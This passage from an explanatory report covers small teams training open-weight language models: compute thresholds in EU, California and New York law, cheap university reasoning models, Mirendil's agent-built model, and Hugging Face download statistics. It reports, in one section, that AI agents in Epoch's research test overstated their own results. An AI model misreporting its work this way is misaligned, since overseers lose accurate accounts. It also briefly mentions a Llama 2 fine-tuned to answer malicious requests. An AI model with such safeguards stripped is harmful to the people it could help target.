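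The NTIA also admitted that tests of released models reveal little about future ones, so proof of danger might come only after a dangerous model was released. It proposed watching the best closed models, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the government then has that long to prepare. This makes good use of the delay, but officials would need skilled staff and access to the closed models. The NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

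The agency listed EleutherAI and Mistral beside Google and Meta as developers of open models. It also used Mistral's release of Mixtral by torrent to show how hard it is to control weights once they are public. But Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, and the agency treated anything below 10 billion as out of scope. That excluded GPT-J, Alpaca and Mistral 7B, some of the best-known models from small teams. The agency recognised that newer small models can match older large ones, and that people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with generators far below the limit.

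In a fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) listed small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals among those who benefit from open weights. In its full report, the agency warned that monitoring could be costly for smaller companies. All of this was advice. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the federal government took up the question again in 2026.

### Whom the laws cover

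Legislators meanwhile had to say in numbers which developers they meant. The table compares four attempts, as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Main thresholds | Treatment of open models | Treatment of those who fine-tune | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | About 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for stricter ones | Excused from some basic duties only | Covered if they use more than a third of the original compute | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
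| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | No exemption | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption | No separate threshold | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption | No separate threshold for ordinary fine-tuning | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

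Of these rules, the EU's AI Act covers the smallest models. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply these duties to models that were trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

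The Commission interprets "open-source licence" narrowly. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, so Alpaca's research-only terms would have disqualified the students from the exemption if their model had been large enough to need it. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify either, because it requires large companies to sign a separate agreement.

The rule for fine-tuning is much more lenient. Its threshold for LLaMA 7B would be a third of the 82,000 GPU-hours used to train the model, or about 27,000. Alpaca's training took 24 GPU-hours, so the Stanford students could have repeated it more than 1,100 times before the rule made them responsible for a new model.

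California's SB 1047 would have demanded more of the developers it covered, requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million, including catastrophes caused with derivatives of their models. If someone fine-tuned a covered model below the limit in the table, the original developer would have kept that responsibility, which open-weight developers strongly opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on different grounds, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

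A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Companies above the revenue limit must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish a report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law counts the compute a developer later uses to fine-tune the model towards that total. Its wording leaves it arguable whether a start-up that lightly alters another company's frontier model has itself trained a frontier model.

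New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training. It also covered models distilled from a covered model at a cost above $5 million, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the revenue limit.

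### How far small teams are from the thresholds

EleutherAI's GPT-J shows the distance. By the six-operations rule, training it took

6 × (6 × 10⁹ weights) × (402 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about 700 times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, 7,000 times below the 10²⁶ used in California and New York, and seven times below the 10²³ at which the Commission's basic duties start. GPT-NeoX-20B, at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, is also below all three. BLOOM and the largest LLaMA would exceed 10²³, but large organisations built both.

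The thresholds also imply rough training costs. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about six million GPU-hours to train, using 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly nine million GPU-hours and cost about $18 million at $2 an hour, while 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $180 million. Mistral's first funding round of €105 million could have paid for the smaller run but not the larger one. A start-up with experienced founders can therefore have few staff and still come under the EU's stricter rules, whose threshold no student group has approached.

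### The case for and against exempting small teams

Small developers have good reason to fear a general duty to test and document models. GPT-J earned its two main authors no revenue to pay for a lawyer or an outside tester. They could have avoided such a duty by not publishing the model, but then other researchers could not have studied it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add that some duties are nearly impossible for open developers of any size to meet. If a law makes developers responsible for later uses, or requires them to guarantee that a model's output always carries a watermark, they cannot comply once other people can alter the weights.

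The strongest objection to an exemption is that neither headcount nor compute measures danger. In the Boston experiment, the version of Llama 2 that answered malicious requests cost $200 more than the version that refused, and none of the four laws would have treated Durbin as the developer of a new covered model. The thresholds would also miss cheap fine-tuning for a narrow harmful skill, which the Berkeley results suggest could work. Developers also keep getting more out of the same compute, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

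The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10²⁵ FLOP, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. That could cover an unusually capable model from a small company, but only after officials learn about it, when the weights may already be public.

Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and mandatory insurance instead of size limits. Developers who released weights would be liable for any catastrophe above a set level of damage, whoever caused it, and would have to insure against it. Insurers would charge according to what a model could do, so a harmless student model would cost nothing to cover, while a university with a dangerous one would pay just as Meta would. This ties the cost to the danger, but someone still has to test a model to show that it is harmless, and a small team may be unable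 to pay for that. Insurers also have no record of such catastrophes on which to base their prices.

Compute thresholds still appeal to legislators because developers can count compute before training ends, but can establish a model's abilities only by testing it. A threshold works reasonably well for choosing who must pay for thorough tests, but it does not show that every model below it is safe. A public body could narrow this gap in testing by running basic tests on smaller models for free, which would spare students the cost.

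Even a complete exemption would not free most small teams from the effects of regulation. If stricter duties led a large company to keep its next model private, teams like those behind Alpaca and Vicuna could not build on it, even though the law placed no duties on them. An exemption gives the most independence to teams that train their own base models, but rising costs have made those teams rare.

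## 2025 and 2026: University reasoning models and one-researcher training runs

Most student groups that released models in 2025 still started from a large company's base model, as the Alpaca team had. They wanted to add reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI had released a preview of o1, which worked this way and was much better at mathematics than earlier models. OpenAI kept its methods private and hid most of the reasoning from users. Within five months, university groups had matched the preview on some mathematics tests after spending a few hundred dollars or less on training.

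A few small teams also trained their own large base models. In October 2026, a start-up announced that a single researcher had trained one with help from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks by itself.

### What DeepSeek published with R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the base version of DeepSeek-V3. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 74.4% for the full o1. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output, and R1 displayed its reasoning in full. The company also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It kept the training data and training code private.

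DeepSeek's paper also described a simple way to teach reasoning. To make an experimental model called R1-Zero, the company used only reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

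Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The training uses no worked solutions. During this training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work.

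The method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek found that smaller models did better when trained on a teacher model's outputs than with reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples instead.

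University groups could therefore use R1 as a teacher or repeat its training method on a small scale, without training a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion weights. The common description of three university projects from that month as responses to R1 is only partly right. TinyZero repeated DeepSeek's method. Stanford's s1 first used a Google model as the teacher and switched to R1 later. Sky-T1 came out ten days before R1.

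### Sky-T1 and the choice of teacher

NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 on 10 January. The group trained it on solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ solved problems in mathematics, programming and science, and a cheap OpenAI model put the solutions into a consistent format. The group then checked the mathematical answers against known ones, ran the programs on test cases, and discarded the failures, which left about 17,000 examples.

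They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 19 hours on eight H100s, a total of 152 GPU-hours, which they priced at about $450. The resulting model, Sky-T1, scored 43.3% on the AIME, close to o1-preview's 44.6%.

Two days after R1 came out, the start-up Bespoke Labs repeated Sky-T1's method with R1 as the teacher. It used the same base model and about as many examples, and its model scored 63.3%. The better teacher therefore seems to have raised the score by about 20 percentage points, or six of the exam's 30 problems. Bespoke Labs reported paying about $800 for R1's answers, more than the computing for Sky-T1's training cost.

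### How s1 used 1,000 examples

The Stanford group wanted to know how few examples would be enough. After removing faulty entries from their 59,029 questions, Muennighoff and colleagues dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and chose a question from it, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length. The final 1,000 questions covered 50 subjects. The group graded only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions to them as correct, but kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

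Selecting the 1,000 examples rather than drawing them at random raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from 36.7% to 50.0%, without any method to lengthen its reasoning. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the full set's score relative to the chosen set's ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The experiment shows that a small set can produce a strong result, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from the larger one.

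The group also found a way to control how long the model reasons, which they called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. A program can insert this marker early to shorten the reasoning, or block it and add the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In one example, s1-32B first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the question after the added "Wait" and counted three.

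Repeating this raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and more could trap the model in a loop. The choice of word made little measurable difference. With two extensions, "Wait" led to one more correct AIME answer than "Hmm".

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. All come from the s1 paper, which took most of the other models' results from their developers. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions.

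| Model | Examples used to teach reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke Labs' model | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

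The s1 paper's summary says that s1-32B beat o1-preview on competition mathematics "by up to 27%". This is a relative gain, equal to 12 percentage points on the AIME, or between three and four problems. On the science questions, s1-32B scored almost 14 points lower than o1-preview.

Longer reasoning may not close that second gap, because it cannot supply facts that a model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports tests of 14 reasoning models, including some whose reasoning the researchers extended with up to twelve "Waits". The extra reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on factual knowledge.

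*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the Stanford group released s1.1 in February 2025, after replacing Gemini's reasoning in the training set with R1's. The share of correct solutions in the set rose to 63.0%. The new model did no better than the original s1-32B on the 2024 AIME, but it solved nine of 15 problems on the first of the two 2025 exams, up from four.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that 1,000 examples were enough because Qwen's training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning merely activated the model's ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later work that presents the same model, treats this as established and calls the ability "latent in pretrained weights". The s1 experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because a test would require giving the same training to different base models and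 the group trained only one.

### TinyZero and the number puzzles

Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and several colleagues released TinyZero on 24 January, four days after R1. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 4, for example, one answer is 25 − 3 × 7. A program can generate any number of these puzzles and check the answers, so the group needed neither a teacher model nor human examples. The model got full reward for a correct equation and a small reward for a wrong one in the right format.

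The group started from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, guessed an answer and stopped. Models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try combinations, check the results and revise them. For multiplication, the models learned to split a problem into easier parts, so the kind of reasoning depended on the task. The group reported that changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm made little difference.

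TinyZero's run on a small model, with 3 billion weights, used two GPUs and cost less than $30. It reproduced part of R1's training process, and the model became good at one number game, which an ordinary program can solve by trying every combination. Some people mistakenly took this to mean that students had reproduced R1 for $30. TinyZero was useful because it let other researchers study this kind of training without a large cluster.

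Another group at Stanford soon used the same game to compare base models. After identical training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved about 60% of the puzzles, and a Llama model of the same size solved about 30%. The researchers noticed that Qwen tended to check its work and go back after a mistake even before this training. When they first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it matched Qwen, even if the examples contained wrong answers. Much of the success of low-cost reasoning projects therefore came from what the base model had learned in pretraining, though a little fine-tuning could sometimes make up for a weaker base model.

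### What the headline prices leave out

The final training run for s1 took about seven GPU-hours and cost less than $50, which news sites reported as the cost of the model. That figure leaves out the other models the group trained to test whether its selection of examples worked. One of those, trained on all 59,000 examples, used 56 times as much computing as the final run. The group also ran two Qwen models on more than 50,000 questions to find the difficult ones.

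By far the largest omission is the base model. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32B version saw all of them, its pretraining took

6 × (32 × 10⁹ weights) × (18 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That would be about three million GPU-hours at the efficiency of the Swiss Apertus run, or $6 million at $2 an hour. The Stanford group's final run used roughly 1/450,000 as many GPU-hours.

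The cost of training the teacher model, R1, is missing too. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's training, not counting pretraining, at $294,000. Some readers took this for the price of the whole model, but it excludes the $5.576 million for the final run of DeepSeek-V3.

Teams that train base models also spend heavily on runs that never become products. Engineers at Hugging Face used about 276,000 GPU-hours for the main training run of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and another 161,000 on test runs and debugging. A software fault forced them to restart after one trillion tokens. *The Smol Training Playbook*, the guide they wrote afterwards, warns of a more basic waste, in which a group gets 100 H100s for three months, picks a model size more or less arbitrarily, and ends up with a model nobody uses. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost over $400,000.

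Even a small dataset can be expensive. Mercor, which sells expert-written training data, found that fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a test of office work. A count of GPU-hours would leave out those experts' time. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), its account of adapting a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, Mercor says that the infrastructure and the trial runs before the final one are often overlooked.

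The low prices still matter for the argument about misuse, because someone can add a narrow skill, good or bad, to a published base model for roughly what it cost to train Sky-T1.

### Arcee's Trinity

Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent its first years adapting other companies' models and then began to train its own. In January 2026, with about 30 employees, it released Trinity Large. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers consist of many separate blocks, and a small part of the network chooses a few of them for each token. This makes training much cheaper than the total size suggests, because the six-operations rule counts only the weights in use:

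6 × (13 × 10⁹ weights) × (17 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is more than 20 times the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model, but less than a seventh of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The main run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Arcee put the cost of the whole effort at $20 million, including salaries, data and two smaller Trinity models, which makes its figure more informative than most. The company had raised roughly $50 million.

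Arcee published the weights under a permissive licence, with a technical report and snapshots from different stages of training. It did not publish the training data, so Trinity is open-weight but not open-source. DatologyAI prepared the data, and Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and also trains open models, provided the cluster. More than eight trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote or rewrote them, so even a team that trains from scratch may rely on existing models for its text.

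### Two kinds of university project

In 2025 Marin, a project led from Stanford, trained a base model with 32 billion weights on about 6.4 trillion tokens. The run took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Trinity. Google sponsored the project by providing chips through the same research programme that had supported the Brown students in 2019. Renting GPUs for the run would have cost around $2 million if they had been used as efficiently as in training Apertus. A small core group did most of the engineering, with help from outside contributors.

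Marin is also more open than Trinity. Its members propose experiments in public before running them, and they publish the code, data and training records, including those of failed attempts. When training of the 32B model became unstable, they changed the model's design partway through and documented the repair, which can help others avoid the same mistakes.

The largest university-led model of 2026, K2-Horizon, came from an institution with far more resources. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open-weight models, lists it as a September release with 375 billion weights and a permissive licence. Its name indicates that it uses 23 billion of them per token. The Institute of Foundation Models, which developed it, has laboratories in three countries and is part of MBZUAI, a university founded by the government of Abu Dhabi. If the institute trained the model on 15 trillion tokens,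 the number used for Apertus, the final run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and renting the hardware would have cost about $4 million.

K2-Horizon scored 37.8 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI released the same day, scored 48.6. So a well-funded university that published a very large base model was still clearly behind the best open-weight companies.

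### Mirendil-Base

On 21 October 2026, the San Francisco start-up Mirendil announced a coding model called Mirendil-Base. Mirendil (2026) reported that one researcher working with AI agents had trained it from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing. If agents can do most of the engineering, a team may no longer need dozens of specialists to train a large model.

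The most detailed description is an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). The researcher and the agents started with no existing training code and built the infrastructure, model design and data processing themselves. They used general-purpose programming libraries and consulted popular open-source projects as examples. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher decided what to try, which results to trust and when to step in. Mirendil used only public data and said it had not distilled another model or trained on synthetic text.

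The company tested how well several models predicted code in repositories outside its training set. It measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of the perplexity used to judge the GPT-2 copies, so lower is better. Kimi K3 scored 0.193 and Mirendil-Base 0.222, ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 and a model from Nvidia. But 字母榜 notes that base models usually do better on this kind of test than models that have had further training. Kimi K3 had that training and still scored best, so its real advantage is probably larger than the gap in scores. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) adds that the test covered seven repositories and did not measure whether the model could write working fixes.

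Mirendil-Base is evidence of what a very small team can train, but it is not an open-weight model, so the public cannot download it. Mirendil's October announcement promised access only through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's machines, and the company has announced no public weights since. According to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), access to Fern, a version with further training, was still "coming soon" on 13 November, and Lor, the company's platform for running agents, was open only by invitation.

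The "one researcher" also had a company behind them. Mirendil has about 20 employees, most of them from leading AI laboratories, and its co-founder Harsh Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026) reports that Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion and signed a contract worth more than $100 million with Google Cloud. The company expects its own models to help build the next one, which suggests that other developers' models wrote most of the code for this one. A team like this still needs access to strong agents, even though it doesn't need anyone else's base weights.

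### How much compute $10 million buys

The budget allows a rough estimate of how close Mirendil-Base came to the EU's threshold. That budget also covered the agents' usage, data processing and earlier experiments, so the final run may have used about half of it.

Two projects suggest how much training compute a dollar buys. At $2 per GPU-hour, the Apertus run got about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a much smaller run, in which one person working in the evenings trained a 3.8-billion-weight model on 65 billion tokens. Training took 43 hours on eight rented B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and the model easily beat GPT-2 on the set of tests that Karpathy had used. The run used 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, nearly three times as much per dollar as Apertus.

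| Price of computing | $5 million on the final run | All $10 million on the final run |
|---|---|---|
| As for Apertus | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| As for Vergnes's model | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Only the last of these four estimates is above 10²⁵. It can be right only if Mirendil spent nothing on agents or experiments and used a large cluster as efficiently as Vergnes used eight chips in one machine. Large clusters usually lose time moving data between chips.

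The amount of training text that each compute estimate implies is a further check. 字母榜 puts the size of Mirendil-Base at between 100 billion and 500 billion weights. If the model uses 20 billion of them per token, a guess based on similar models, 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to 23 trillion tokens and 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 63 trillion. Trinity's developers used 17 trillion. The lower estimates are therefore more likely, and the model's training compute was probably at most half the EU's threshold.

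Mirendil, a small company, was already training two larger models in October, the bigger of which has at least two trillion weights. If it spent $100 million on a single run, about the value of the Google contract, it would get between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same prices. That would be well above the EU's threshold and possibly above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in California and New York.

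### Whether agents can do the research as well

Mirendil's agents worked in a field where people had already published most of the important methods. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on a test in which agents had to come up with a method themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique that the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked agents to invent a method that improved training by as much.

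The agents could spend thousands of dollars of GPU time on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, despite having prior knowledge of it.

Prime Intellect saw something similar on a much smaller problem. It gave agents the code for training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and asked them to reach a set level of accuracy in fewer steps. The agents knew a better method existed but not what it was. No run produced a fundamentally new method. In another test, from July 2026, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

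Epoch's experiment covered one technique and a handful of models at one point in time. The following month, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

These results are compatible with Mirendil's. A researcher who knows which methods work can hand the coding and debugging to agents, but Mirendil's researcher still made the main decisions. Small teams can therefore cut back on engineers sooner than on experienced researchers. Small teams also depend on others continuing to publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, because agents are much better at implementing a known method than at finding a new one.

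Even with agents, developers must still pay for chips, and 字母榜 notes that $10 million is far beyond most individuals and small teams. If expertise becomes easier to obtain, the ability to train a strong base model will depend more on money for computing. Compute thresholds would then be more useful than employee counts for finding developers who can train one. A lone researcher also has no colleagues to check a model before its release, which is a problem because the agents in Epoch's test overstated their own results.

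## 2025 and 2026: How fast and how widely small teams' models spread

The best-known releases by students and start-ups drew attention within days, but Vicuna's GitHub stars and Llama 3-V's place on a trending list do not show how many people used the models. Researchers measure use mostly by counting downloads from Hugging Face. These counts have serious faults, but however researchers have adjusted them, a tiny share of models accounts for most downloads, and few of the leading language models came from small teams.

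### What a download count measures

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder of files with a public page. Lambert and Brand explain that any web request for a model's files counts as a download. A person who clicks a link adds one to the count, and so does a program that fetches the model again each time it starts.

Automated requests can far outnumber human ones. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, load a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever they test their code. Longpre and colleagues point out that each test adds to the model's download count, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else.

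The counting method can greatly change download totals. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That figure comes from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day and found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over more than five years. The small model's raw count for seven months was about 70% of their total for nearly the whole site.

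Other practices make download counts too low. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and cloud providers keep their own copies. People also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China, or by torrent, as with Mistral 7B. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in its downloads.

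Converted copies cause a different problem because each has its own repository and download count. Many people who run models at home use GGUF, a file format for personal computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. When someone downloads a student model to run on a laptop, the download may therefore be counted for whoever converted the model instead of for the students.

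Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to Hugging Face's autumn report. The number of new models can therefore rise without more people making them.

Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the automated traffic. They counted each user once a day and often ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, reasoning that people who want a model usually download it early. Ignoring later downloads removes automated downloads of old models, but also some real use. For example, it would drop every download of EleutherAI's Pythia models after their first year, although researchers still use them.

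### The ATOM Report's data

To reduce noise, Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and sentence-comparison models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

Their record has two weaknesses here. Hugging Face gave them monthly histories for only six developers, all of them companies: Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. They began recording every public model daily only in July 2025. For most small teams' models released before that date, their data doesn't cover the first weeks after release, when Alpaca, Vicuna and s1 became famous.

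The other weakness is a change in method. The download total up to July 2025 excludes days with abnormally high counts, identified by a standard test that flags values far outside the range of the middle half. The figures added to it from August onward are unfiltered. Some of the reported sixfold growth in cumulative downloads, from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026, may therefore be automated traffic that the earlier filter would have caught.

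### The Relative Adoption Metric

Raw totals favour small models, which are cheap to run and which programmers often load in automated tests. They also favour old models, which have had longer to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age, using a score they call the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

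D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after release. The cutoff, C₁₀, is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class, b, at the same age. The score is available at seven ages, from 7 days to a year. A score of 1 means the model's downloads equal the cutoff.

They chose the tenth-highest count because a few models have far more downloads than the rest. Among models with one to five billion weights, a single very popular model can raise the average to about ten times the median but barely changes the tenth-highest count.

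Suppose a student group publishes a model with 3 billion weights and records 60,000 downloads in 14 days. The cutoff for that size and age is 84,000, so

RAM = 60,000 / 84,000 ≈ 0.71.

The cutoff rises quickly. To keep the same score, the students would need about 357,000 downloads after 30 days and more than a million after 60. If interest faded and they had only 150,000 after 60 days, their score would be 0.1.

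DeepSeek OCR, a model of the same size that reads text in images, scored 15.45 after 14 days. The table compares it with a small model that Alibaba released in February 2026, with RAM scores in brackets.

| Days after release | Cutoff, 1–5 billion weights | DeepSeek OCR | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 302,000 (12.68) | 166,000 (6.97) |
| 14 | 84,000 | 1.3 million (15.45) | 751,000 (8.93) |
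| 30 | 500,000 | 4.3 million (8.59) | 2.4 million (4.80) |
| 60 | 1.5 million | 9.4 million (6.11) | 6.3 million (4.09) |

DeepSeek had over 20 times as many downloads as the invented student model at the same age. The student model would still have done very well by ordinary standards. RAM compares a model only with the most successful models of its size, so a model can score below 1 without having failed.

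A model's early score is also a poor predictor of its later score. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, scored 4.16 after a week and 0.78 after 90 days, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.64 to 9.55. DeepSeek OCR's score had fallen to 2.30 after six months, still above the cutoff.

RAM compares similar models, which is fairer than comparing raw totals, but it uses the same file requests and so has the same faults. If programmers use one small model in their automated tests but not others like it, that model's score rises without any new users.

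### How concentrated downloads are

By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, even after removing repeat requests. The summer figure implies only about 426,000. A model's lifetime download total cannot fall, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of these models, the two analyses must have counted downloads or models differently.

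Another widely repeated figure is probably a mistake. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim, rounding the share to nearly half. But Longpre and colleagues, who include the spring review's authors, give the same 49.6% as the share of a larger group, the 2,875 models that had ranked among the top 200 in at least one week since 2020.

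These problems don't change the general picture. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. Even within this group, the top ten received 24.8% of downloads and the top 100 received 53.4%.

Most of these downloads went to small and fairly old models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads of models of known size, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. None of the 25 most downloaded models of early 2026 came out that year, and 13 date from 2022.

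The models people talk about are mostly not the most downloaded ones. Users can "like" a model on Hugging Face, much as they can star a project on GitHub. Only one model was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads in 2026. Kimi K3 had about 60 downloads for every like, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000. Likes come mainly in the weeks after a release, when people are reading about it, while downloads come mainly from software that already depends on a model. Much of the fame of student models rests on trending lists and stars, which are much more like likes than downloads.

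### Where small teams stand

None of these sources sorts developers by team size. Lambert and Brand group models by organisation, number of weights and the region where the developer is headquartered. The summer report, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, compares countries and companies.

Longpre and colleagues come closest, because they separate companies from online communities and from users with no stated affiliation. But Mistral in 2023, with two dozen employees, would still count as industry. A Google engineer who posts a model from a personal account would count as unaffiliated, just as a student would.

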